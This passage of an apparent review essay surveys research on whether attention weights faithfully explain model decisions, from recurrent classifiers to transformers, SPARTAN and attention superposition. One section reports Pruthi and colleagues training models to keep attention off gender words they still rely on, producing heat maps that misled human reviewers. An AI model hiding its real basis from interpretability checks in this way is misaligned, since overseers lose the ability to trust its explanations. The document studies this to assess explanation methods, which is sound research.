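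To get around this, they removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They ranked items by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than random order, but often took more than ranking by gradient. In ten of the 16 models that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

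Many decisions also flipped very late. Some of the models attended over hundreds of words, and softmax usually gives most of the weight to a few of them. In the recurrent models, the prediction often survived the removal of those few and changed only after most of the words were gone, so a sparse heat map was misleading about how much of the text supported the decision.

The amount of mixing mattered here too. Decisions flipped much sooner when each word's vector mixed in information from only its close neighbours, and sooner still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better.

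### An explanation need not be the only one

In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations but criticized the search for alternative weights. A film review in the dataset has 179 words on average, and a two-class prediction comes down to a single number. Fixing that number and the sum of the weights still leaves 177 directions in which the weights can vary, so it's unsurprising that a separate search for each text finds something. No trained model produced the weights that the search finds. The existence of a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

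Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they retrained the classifiers with every word weighted equally. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is at best 1. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other, the baseball and hockey task where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because attention that a model doesn't need is a poor test case. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

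Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each classifier from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied from that alone. The weights were quite stable for short film reviews, but for medical notes on patients without diabetes they varied so much that the extreme alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less impressive.

The third test supplied attention weights to a simpler network, which processed each word separately and averaged the results using those weights.

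| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent classifier's weights were the most useful on all three tasks. This is good evidence that attention had picked out words that carry information about the answer, and supports the optimistic view of how attention relates to the data. It's weaker evidence about what the recurrent classifier itself used. A model trained to attend differently could move the information about "waste" into the vector for "was" and read it there. Its weights would then accurately reflect its own behaviour but be useless to a network that receives only the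 word "was".

The last row of the table depends on the fourth test, in which an alternative counts only if a single model can produce it for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models to match the original predictions while moving away from the original attention, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. With λ at zero the attention stayed close to the original, at an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.10. With larger values, they could train models with different attention, at a cost that varied by task. On long film reviews the divergence reached 0.615 with no loss of accuracy. On the diabetes notes a divergence of 0.409 was free,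 but at 0.646 the F1 score had dropped from 0.775 to 0.690.

So the reply only partly succeeds. Searching for alternative attention weights separately for each text exaggerated how freely attention can vary, but the stricter test still produced trained models with similar predictions and very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this, and warn against treating attention as the only true account of how a model links inputs to outputs.

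### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, made the problem practical. They chose tasks in which certain words are known to be needed for full accuracy, and trained models to keep attention off those words by adding a penalty to the usual training error:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - m),$$

where $m$ is the share of attention on the forbidden words. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07 when half of the attention falls on them, and it approaches zero as their share does. These are the results at that setting:

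| Task and model | Attention on forbidden words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician, recurrent | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Gender from a biography, recurrent | 96.8% → under 0.000001% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| Gender from a biography, BERT | 99.7% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment of a review, recurrent | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |
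| Sentiment of a review, BERT | 96.2% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.7% | 50.4% |

In the first three rows, the forbidden words are gender words such as "she" and "Mr". In the last two, they are all the words of the review, which Pruthi and colleagues joined to an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. The recurrent model lost much of its accuracy on the review task, so hiding a model's use of forbidden words can make it less accurate.

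BERT is a transformer, and its figures are for the head that attended most to the forbidden words. Its prediction comes from a special classification token. Pruthi and colleagues blocked all attention between the forbidden words and the other words, so the information could reach that token only along edges with almost no weight. A tiny weight can still matter if the vector it multiplies is large. In a simpler model that doesn't mix information between words, the vectors of the forbidden words grew during training to make up for the lost attention. The recurrent model instead moved the information into neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention on the gender words to zero after training, it still identified the gender correctly more than 99% of the time.

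Another of their experiments bears on whether attention reveals the structure of the data. They trained models to copy a sequence, reverse it, or swap each pair of neighbouring symbols, so that every output symbol has one known source. Ordinary training put 94 to 99% of the attention on the correct source, much as the optimistic view would predict. When training strongly penalised attention to the correct source, that share fell below 0.1%, yet accuracy stayed at 99.8% for reversing and swapping, though it dropped to 92.9% for copying. Training on such tasks evidently tends to produce a correct attention pattern, but a model can do well without one.

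### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of this argument is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers want a plausible explanation, while others want a faithful one. If plausibility is enough, alternative heat maps are no objection, and the right test is to ask people. Pruthi and colleagues did ask people. Three graduate students looked at predictions of whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician, with the attention weights highlighted, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender words for part of their accuracy. Asked how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, they gave the manipulated heat maps 2.67 and the ordinary ones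 3.00. The manipulated maps were therefore quite plausible and badly unfaithful. (The 66% may not be accurate either, since removing the gender words costs only about three points of accuracy.)

The exchange supports several narrower claims, but not the strong claim that attention is never an explanation. In recurrent classifiers, the size of a weight is a noisy guide to how much a word matters, and a gradient is often a better one. A heat map also doesn't prove that a model ignores something if whoever trained the model had a reason to hide it. The Pruthi experiments don't show that ordinary training hides anything, because they used a penalty designed to do so.

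Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether an input supports or opposes a prediction. In a review that praises the service and calls the food garbage, both phrases can get large weights even though they push the prediction in opposite directions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the most-attended input and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if that input supported the prediction. On three datasets, the model became more confident in 28 to 40% of cases, which means the input had been evidence against the prediction. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which does have a sign, reduced these cases to between 2 and 6%.

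### Tests on transformers

Except for those on BERT and a few models that answer questions about images, these results come from networks with one attention layer on top of a recurrent or convolutional one. Transformers have many layers and heads. They have no recurrent network to spread information between words, but their earlier layers can do that. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how the debate led researchers away from looking at attention patterns and towards switching heads off and measuring what changes.

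A small transformer trained on a number theory problem allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026), a two-layer model distinguishes elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1 with more than 98% accuracy. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank reflects how many rational solutions it has. The model's input is a list of 128 numbers computed from the curve, at positions 1 to 128, and the numbers at prime positions determine all the others.

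Attention reflected this fact well. Konda trained 50 copies of the model, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to other positions. But it was a poor guide to which primes mattered. Konda used activation patching from rank-0 curves to rank-1 curves, one position at a time, and measured how much of the difference between the two outputs each patch restored:

| Position | Share of the difference restored | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
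|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3.4% | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 3.1% | 0.095 |
| 19 | 2.2% | 0.029 |
| 7 | 1.8% | 0.069 |
| 11 | under 1% | 0.101 |

Position 31 ranks first by patching but gets almost no attention in this head. Position 11 gets the most attention of the positions listed but isn't among the top ten by patching, although the non-primes 9, 25 and 26 are.

This is a real mismatch, but I wouldn't

 treat the patching column as the truth and the attention column as the error. The weights come from one head, and others may read position 31. The effects are also small and close together. And Konda found that the neuron that best separates the two ranks weights the primes almost exactly as the Mestre–Nagao sum does, a classical estimate of rank in which a prime $p$ counts in proportion to $\log p / p$. That gives 11 about twice the weight of 31, so on this pair the neuron agrees with attention and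 not with patching.

Evidence from language models is weaker than it first appears. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model retain earlier context by attracting attention. They raised the attention scores of these tokens in every head of four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The strongest setting increased the tokens' average weight by 16 to 24% in relative terms, for instance from 0.0113 to 0.0131, so only a small part of the total attention moved.

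GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama model got worse, though in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention reflects what a model does but doesn't cause it. But they confirmed the increase in attention only for words five tokens back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. Pushing every head in the same direction is also a crude intervention, and its failure to help doesn't show that the original weights were unimportant.

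Their other argument doesn't follow from their results. They tested whether models could recall a name from earlier in a text, and report that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict success. But at 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B, whose attention falls more slowly, ranked the right name above three wrong ones in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the smaller Llama model. One would expect this result if the rate did matter.

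*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model told not to use a certain word. Averaged over heads, the forbidden word in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model used it anyway and 1.2% when it complied. "Do not" got 0.6% in both cases. The overall attention pattern therefore doesn't help tell the two outcomes apart, though an average like this could easily hide a few heads that behave differently.

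Attention can be necessary for an answer and still be poor evidence of whether the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated attention was in three open models that answer questions about images, using entropy and the number of separate regions the attention covered. Neither measure detectably correlated with correctness across 3,090 questions. Even the best combination of attention features explained at most 8% of the variation in whether answers were right, and under 1% for two of the three models. For example, when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma focused tightly on a single region and wrongly answered no.

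Hiding the most-attended 30% of the image lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another, so the models relied on what they attended to. Hiding any 30% would probably lower accuracy somewhat, so these figures don't show how well attention picks out the parts that matter most. The finding about correctness is also narrower than the claims of 2019, because a model can use the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. In that case, its attention pattern accurately shows which part it used.

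Mann and colleagues did find some information about correctness in attention when they trained a classifier on all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier scored the right one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that read the model's internal vectors at a single layer reached about 96%.

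## The view that sparsity must be trained in before attention shows causes

Lei and colleagues argue that attention won't reliably show causes unless a penalty during training pushes it off tokens that the model doesn't depend on. They train their transformer, SPARTAN, with a penalty on every connection between the objects in a scene, while requiring it to predict the next state as well as a model trained without the penalty. However, Pruthi and colleagues showed that a penalty during training can also push attention off words that a model depends on.

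### Why no threshold is safe

Lei and colleagues consider a scene in which only one object affects the object whose next state the model has to predict. An ordinary transformer can succeed as long as its attention weight on the cause is above zero, whatever the weights on the other objects.

Suppose ball A is about to hit ball C, while balls B and D are far away. When C's token attends to the others, a head gives A a weight of 0.1 and B and D 0.45 each. (C's own state is available through the residual stream.) Training can compensate for the small weight by making A's value vector ten times as long, and later layers can ignore the input from B and D. The prediction is then perfect, but no threshold on the attention weights recovers the graph. A threshold of 0.05 keeps all three edges, 0.2 keeps only the two false ones, and 0.5 keeps none.

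Ordinary training may rarely produce such perverse weights. Nichani and colleagues prove that, in their task, gradient descent moves attention toward the true parent. But the perverse weights give the same low prediction error as sensible ones, so low error doesn't guarantee that the attention pattern matches the graph.

Suppose the model can switch edges off completely, and training adds a small penalty for each edge that stays on. The model predicts just as well with only the edge from A as with all three edges, but keeping all three triples the penalty. Switching off every edge removes the penalty, but then the model fails to predict the collision. If the model has to stay accurate, the penalty is therefore lowest when it keeps only the edge from A, which is the true graph.

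The idea comes from causal discovery, where some methods look for the graph with the fewest edges that still fits the data. Those methods typically find one graph for a whole dataset. Lei and colleagues instead minimise the average number of connections over all the states in the data, so the graph can differ from one moment to the next.

### Gates and paths

SPARTAN keeps the usual queries, keys and values, and adds a gate to each attention edge:

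$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad h_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})\, v_j}{\sum_t \exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The gate $A_{ij}$ is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and $\sigma$ turns the score into the probability that the gate is open. A score of 5 opens the gate 99.3% of the time, and a score of −5 opens it 0.7% of the time. The scores depend on the current state of the objects, so the gates do too.

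The gates act after the softmax, so the denominator still includes the objects behind closed gates. Closing one gate therefore doesn't raise the weights on the others, and the remaining weights can add up to less than 1. If all the gates for an object are closed, it receives nothing, which isn't possible in ordinary softmax attention, and the model predicts its next state from its current state alone.

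A closed gate blocks an object's value vector, but the object still has a small influence through the same denominator. For example, suppose $d = 64$ and two objects have scores of 5 and −5, so the second object's gate is closed. The first object gets a weight of 0.78. If the second object changes and its score drops to −10, its gate stays closed, but the first object's weight rises to 0.87.

Gradient descent can't adjust an on/off choice directly, because a tiny change in the score usually leaves the gate unchanged. Lei and colleagues therefore use a standard method, the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the score and passes the result through a steep S-shaped curve. The output is usually close to 0 or 1, but it changes smoothly with the score, so gradient descent can adjust the score.

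Gates in a single layer don't settle which objects influence which, since information can travel in stages. SPARTAN tracks the stages with a path matrix,

$$\bar{A} = (A^{(L)} + I)\cdots(A^{(2)} + I)(A^{(1)} + I),$$

where $A^{(l)}$ holds the gates of layer $l$ and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which carries every token's own vector forward. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of paths from token $j$ to token $i$.

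Take three tokens and two layers. In the first layer token 2 reads from token 1, in the second token 3 reads from token 2, and all other gates are closed:

$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 in the bottom left corner counts one path from token 1 to token 3, which goes through token 2 because token 3 never reads from token 1 directly. If the two layers were swapped, that entry would be 0, because token 3 would read from token 2 before token 2 had received anything from token 1. If token 3 also read from token 1 directly in the second layer, the entry would be 2.

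SPARTAN counts object $j$ as a local cause of object $i$ whenever the entry is at least 1. Pitis and colleagues also multiplied attention matrices across layers, but their entries were fractions and needed a cut-off. SPARTAN's entries are whole numbers, and 0 means that no path exists.

The penalty is the sum of all the entries, so it applies to paths rather than single edges. It rises steeply as gates open. With five tokens, three layers and every gate open, there are 43 paths from each token to each of the others.

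### Pruning only while the error stays low

The simplest way to apply the charge is to add $\lambda_s|\bar{A}|$ to the prediction error, where $|\bar{A}|$ is the number of paths and $\lambda_s$ is the price of each. Lei and colleagues found the results sensitive to the price, and too high a price removed every connection. They therefore set a target $\tau$, equal to the error of a fully connected model, and minimise the number of paths subject to reaching it:

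$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[|\bar{A}|\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] - \tau\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for its prediction error. The multiplier $\lambda$ now applies to the error instead of the paths. It starts high, so training first focuses on reducing the error. Once the error drops below $\tau$, $\lambda$ shrinks and training shifts toward reducing the number of paths. If pruning removes a connection needed for accurate prediction, the error rises above $\tau$ and $\lambda$ grows again. In the training run that Lei and colleagues plot, the number of edges first increases while the model learns how the objects move, then gradually falls with no loss of accuracy.

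### Pong, a physics simulation and traffic

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on three kinds of scene. The objects in Interventional Pong are two paddles, the ball and the score. The ball always affects the paddles, because they follow it. A paddle affects the ball only when they collide, and the ball affects the score only when it crosses the left or right boundary. CREATE is a two-dimensional physics simulation with three balls, a wall, a ladder that balls climb and a cannon that launches them. The third is real traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset, with about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines per scene. The model takes up to one second of movement as input and predicts where one vehicle will go over the next nine seconds.

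In the two simulations, some of the training data has altered physics, such as gravity on the left side of the Pong field. An extra token identifies the alteration but not the objects it affects. The model must learn which objects are affected, and a path from the token to an object indicates that the object is one of them.

The structural Hamming distance is the number of edges that one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the correct graph. These are the averages:

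| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer with a threshold | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| Network with one fixed sparse graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | not tested |

Lei and colleagues helped the transformer by giving it whichever threshold brought its graphs closest to the true ones, which required knowing the true graphs in advance. Even so, it produced plainly false edges, such as one from the score to the ball, and better thresholds wouldn't have closed the gap.

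However, this isn't quite a test of Pitis and colleagues' method, because their attention blocks had no residual stream and the transformer here has one. An empty graph would also have been a useful comparison. In Pong, only two edges between different objects are always present, so a model that predicted no edges might have scored about as well as the thresholded transformer.

The penalty on paths reduced accuracy almost not at all. SPARTAN's prediction error was 8.60 in Pong (8.83 for the transformer), 246.6 in CREATE (265.5) and 0.52 in traffic (0.51). Language models may be able to do without just as much of their attention. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) kept the original loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters while using about 0.4% of their attention edges.

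The traffic result is the weakest of the three. The graphs it treats as true are human judgments about which vehicles matter to the driver, and Lei and colleagues call these labels subjective and use them only as a qualitative reference. SPARTAN's graphs are closer to these judgments, which is some evidence that the graphs are sensible.

### Removing objects and changing the rules

A model that has learned the right causes should predict equally well when everything else disappears. For each object, Lei and colleagues removed all the objects that don't affect it according to the reference graph, and measured how much the prediction error changed:

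| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 24.5% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary transformer | 1,140.2% | 138.2% | 32.8% |
| Transformer that attends only to nearby objects | not tested | not tested | 25.5% |
| Network with one fixed sparse graph | 22.2% | 73.6% | not tested |

This is better evidence than the graph distances, because it involves an intervention and doesn't depend on a threshold. The ordinary transformer clearly relied on objects that don't affect the outcome. But some of the gap in Pong may come from unfamiliarity. A Pong scene always has the same four objects, so a scene with some of them missing is unlike anything in the training data, and a dense model could have learned to depend on the mere presence of a token. Traffic scenes vary in their number of vehicles, and the ordinary transformer did much less badly on them.

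The fixed graph did slightly better than SPARTAN in Pong, where the true graph hardly changes, and much worse in CREATE, where it changes often. This is the expected pattern if a local graph has a real advantage. In traffic, attending only to nearby objects helped less than SPARTAN's gates did, probably because a car far ahead in the same lane can matter more than a close one in the opposite lane. Lei and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt to make traffic models more robust by altering the training data, which reached 22%.

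SPARTAN's own figures are well above zero. Some of its edges are wrong, and the leak through the softmax denominator may also contribute, because removing an object takes its term out of the denominator and raises the weights on the remaining objects.

Lei and colleagues then gave each model five trajectories from an environment with altered physics, without revealing the alteration. SPARTAN adapted by searching for the extra token that best fitted the five trajectories. It had the lowest errors, both for alterations from its training data and for new situations, such as combinations of two alterations in Pong or more ladders and cannons in CREATE. For alterations from its training data, it often did as well as it would have if told which one applied.

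It's hard to say how much of this is due to sparsity. The ordinary transformer adapted by changing its weights, which is difficult to do well with five examples, while SPARTAN had to find only one vector. The network with a fixed graph used the same kind of search as SPARTAN, but it had a different architecture and predicted less accurately to begin with.

Ebersberger's master's thesis, *Using Sparse Transformers as World Models to Improve Generalization* (2025), provides some independent evidence. It combined a sparsity penalty with a threshold on attention in a model of Minigrid, a simple grid world. The model predicted transitions more accurately than an ordinary transformer and varied less between training runs, especially with little data. This supports the claim that sparsity helps a model generalise, which is weaker than the claim that the surviving edges are causes.

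### When the cheapest graph is the wrong one

Lei and colleagues have not proved when their method finds the true graph. A proof would have to establish identifiability, meaning that the data and the assumptions leave only one possible answer. Without such a proof, the sparsest accurate graph is not guaranteed to be the right one, and redundant variables can make it wrong.

Suppose two crates stand on a lift, and a display shows their combined weight. How far the lift sinks next depends on both crates, so the true causal graph has two edges, one from each crate. A model that reads only the display needs one edge and is just as accurate, so a penalty on edges favours the false graph. If someone unplugged the display, the lift would sink just as far, but the model's prediction would fail.

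Training data in which the display is sometimes broken would fix this, because the false graph would no longer be accurate. The argument for sparsity therefore depends on data varied enough to separate a cause from something that carries the same information. The altered environments in Pong and CREATE provide some of that variety, but the traffic data has no interventions.

An unobserved cause produces the opposite error. In the traffic task Lei and colleagues describe, the model receives vehicle tracks and map lines. If those inputs don't show that a light has turned red, the braking of a car in the next lane is useful evidence that it has. Removing the edge between the two cars would make the prediction worse, so the constraint keeps it, even though one car's braking doesn't cause the other to stop.

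True edges can also disappear if they rarely matter, because the target applies to the average error. If a collision happens in one step out of 1,000 and ignoring it adds 5 to the error on that step, the average rises by only 0.005. A model whose average error is 0.01 below the target can then drop the edge and still satisfy the constraint.

The method also starts with much of the structure. In the two simulations, Lei and colleagues used the true outline of every object to divide up the images, and encoded each object separately. SPARTAN had to learn how the objects interact but not what they are. Nobody divides the tokens of a text this way, and there one word can contribute to several facts and one fact can be spread over several words.

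When Lei and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS in 2025, they replaced "Learning Local Causation" in its title with "Attending to What Matters". The new wording fits the evidence better, although the abstract still refers to local causal graphs.

A preference for few edges also makes sense only if the world has few edges. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked this in eight simulated robot tasks by calculating the exact derivative of every next-state variable with respect to every current one. A derivative of zero means that a small change in the current variable has no immediate effect on the next-state variable. In four tasks, none of the derivatives between state variables stayed at zero throughout, while between 5% and 19% did in the other four.

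Sparsity that comes and goes was more common. In a task where a robot finger turns an object, half of the derivatives were zero when the finger wasn't touching the object, and none were zero when it was pushing. This favours local graphs over fixed ones, but it also means that the correct graph is sometimes completely dense, so a model that removed edges during contact would be wrong. The result may understate how sparse these tasks are in practice, because Pandaram and colleagues treated anything above $10^{-12}$ as an influence.

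They also object that a method like SPARTAN requires tuning the amount of sparsity. Setting an error target mostly avoids this problem, because the required accuracy then determines the number of edges. Someone still has to choose the target, and the error of a fully connected model is only a convenient choice.

### Recovering springs and masses

There is a theorem for a related problem. Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, use SPARTAN to recover the hidden constants of a physical system, such as a spring's stiffness, from recordings of its motion. The constants are fixed within a recording but differ between recordings. One network compresses a recording into a short list of numbers, and SPARTAN must then reproduce the motion from those numbers and the starting state.

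A model can predict accurately even if the numbers it stores don't each correspond to one constant. Suppose $\theta_0$ affects only the variable $x_0$, and $\theta_1$ affects only $x_1$. A model could store the mixtures $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + \theta_1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 - \theta_1)$ and predict perfectly. Each variable would then depend on both numbers, which takes four edges instead of two, so a penalty on edges favours the unmixed version.

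The proof makes the argument for the sparsest accurate model rigorous, but only for edges from constants to state variables, not for edges between objects. It shows that any model that reproduces the motion must contain every edge of the true graph, after a suitable reordering of its numbers. It then assumes that the learned graph has no more edges than the true one, so the two graphs must be the same.

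Even with the right graph, some constants can remain mixed. Let $\mathrm{Ch}(i)$ be the variables that constant $i$ affects, and $\mathrm{Pa}(a)$ the constants that affect variable $a$. The model separates all the constants if

$$\bigcap_{a \in \mathrm{Ch}(i)} \mathrm{Pa}(a) = \{i\} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In words, no other constant may affect everything that $i$ affects.

For example, a particle on a spring of stiffness $k$ might have damping $c_x$ for its horizontal motion and $c_y$ for its vertical motion. The horizontal motion depends on $c_x$ and $k$, and the vertical motion on $c_y$ and $k$. Only $k$ affects both, so it passes the test. $c_x$ fails because $k$ also affects the horizontal motion, so a model could store $c_x + k$ in place of $c_x$ without needing any more edges.

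If the spring goes slack near the centre, the horizontal motion there depends on $c_x$ alone, so a model that had stored $c_x + k$ would now need a second edge to subtract $k$. Baumgartner and colleagues prove that we can also take the intersection over all the local graphs, so each additional local graph can help to separate the constants and none can make them harder to separate. A model with one fixed graph can't take advantage of this.

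The theorem comes with several conditions:

- No constant may be redundant. If two springs have exactly the same effect, the motion depends only on their combined stiffness. This condition excludes cases like the display in the lift.
- The system must be able to move between all the regions of its state space. A planet that orbits clockwise never starts to orbit anticlockwise, so a model could use a different code for each direction.
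- The number of constants must be known.
- Training must find a graph at least as sparse as the true one.

The last condition was difficult to meet in practice because, by the time pruning starts, a transformer's attention may have become so concentrated that the gradients almost vanish and the model can hardly reorganise. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large attention scores.

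They tested four simulated systems, with eight training runs for each model. They measured how well each learned number correlated with its own true constant, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| System | Type of graph that should suffice | Fixed sparse graph | Ordinary transformer | SPARTAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two damped particles, one on a spring | Fixed | Close to 1 | Lower and more variable | Close to 1 |
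| Four masses joined by six springs | Fixed | Close to 1 | Lower and more variable | Close to 1 |
| One particle on a spring that goes slack | Local only | Partial | Below the fixed graph | High |
| Five colliding balls | Local only | Fails | High | High |

All the models reproduced the motion about equally well, but they differed greatly in how they stored the constants, and in most cases the difference matched the theory. This is the most direct support for the starting point of Lei and colleagues.

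Two of the systems don't fit the theorem exactly. The first would have failed the test with a single particle, so Baumgartner and colleagues added a second one without a spring. In the other system, balls of different masses collide elastically. As the researchers point out elsewhere in the paper, an elastic collision depends only on the ratio of the two masses, and treating the masses as separate constants breaks the condition on redundancy. The theorem therefore doesn't obviously explain why SPARTAN did well on this system.

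The ordinary transformer also did well there, without any penalty on paths. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that softmax attention already tends somewhat toward sparse patterns, as Pitis and colleagues had found in simple scenes. Training for sparsity was evidently unnecessary in this system, where most interactions last a single time step, but SPARTAN was the only model that reliably separated the constants in all four.

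## The view that modules lie in weights and features, not attention patterns

SPARTAN had one token for each object, but in a language model each token's vector holds many pieces of information, and a head can use different pieces in different texts. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that a whole head's attention pattern, however sparse, is the wrong unit for identifying modules. They look for modules in weights and features instead. Features are directions in a token's vector that each represent something, such as the text being about Zambia.

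### What a head's pattern leaves out

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines an early-layer head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that this head helps to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also does two unrelated things. The model splits the year 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. In long words such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour. Each attention pattern is easy to interpret by itself, but anyone who looked only at line breaks would miss the other two behaviours.

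The tokens an edge connects don't always show what the edge represents. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector for "a", and the attending head seems to link places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They only partly understand this head, because many of its other edges don't clearly link such places.

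### Two functions and two heads

In attention superposition, one function is spread over several of a layer's heads, and each head takes part in several functions.

Suppose a layer has two functions to perform for the last token of a text. The first copies a name from token X, and the second copies a verb tense from token Y. The obvious design gives each function its own head, but this one produces the same output:

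| | Weight on X | Weight on Y | Multiplier for names | Multiplier for tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

For names, the two heads together read X with a weight of 1.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 1, and Y with a weight of 1.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0. For tenses, the weights are 0 for X and 1 for Y. Both heads look diffuse, although each function reads from exactly one token. Switching off head 2 spoils both functions. The name then gets weights of 1.125 on X and 0.375 on Y, and the tense gets −0.375 on X and −0.125 on Y. Neither head is a functional module, and sorting whole heads into communities couldn't separate the two functions.

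Now suppose both functions read from X. A single head could attend to X with a weight of 1 and write the name and the tense in different directions. Its attention pattern would be clean even though the head does two jobs. Luger and colleagues point out that this is not superposition, because later layers can read the two directions separately. A head with several jobs is therefore not evidence that functions are spread over heads, and they don't know whether their line-width head is like this one.

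The evidence for spreading is mixed. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. Each replacement had 100,000 features, each of which moved information along its own weighted combination of the original heads' patterns, much as names do in the table. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features more often linked unrelated tokens. The researchers considered this moderate evidence of superposition. But some of the loss would be expected from making any model less flexible.

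In May 2026 Luger and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, wrote that they still had no confirmed example in a real large language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to make out in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together.

### Thousands of small heads

If a layer's functions don't match its heads, one remedy is to train a replacement with many more heads, each too small to do much. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call theirs Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It gets the same input as the original layer and learns to reproduce its output. Each small head computes

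$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a single number instead of a vector, and writes the result along one fixed direction. For each token, only the heads with the largest $z_i$ contribute to the output.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Small heads per layer | Small heads active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

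Many of the small heads have narrow functions. When Llama processes "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

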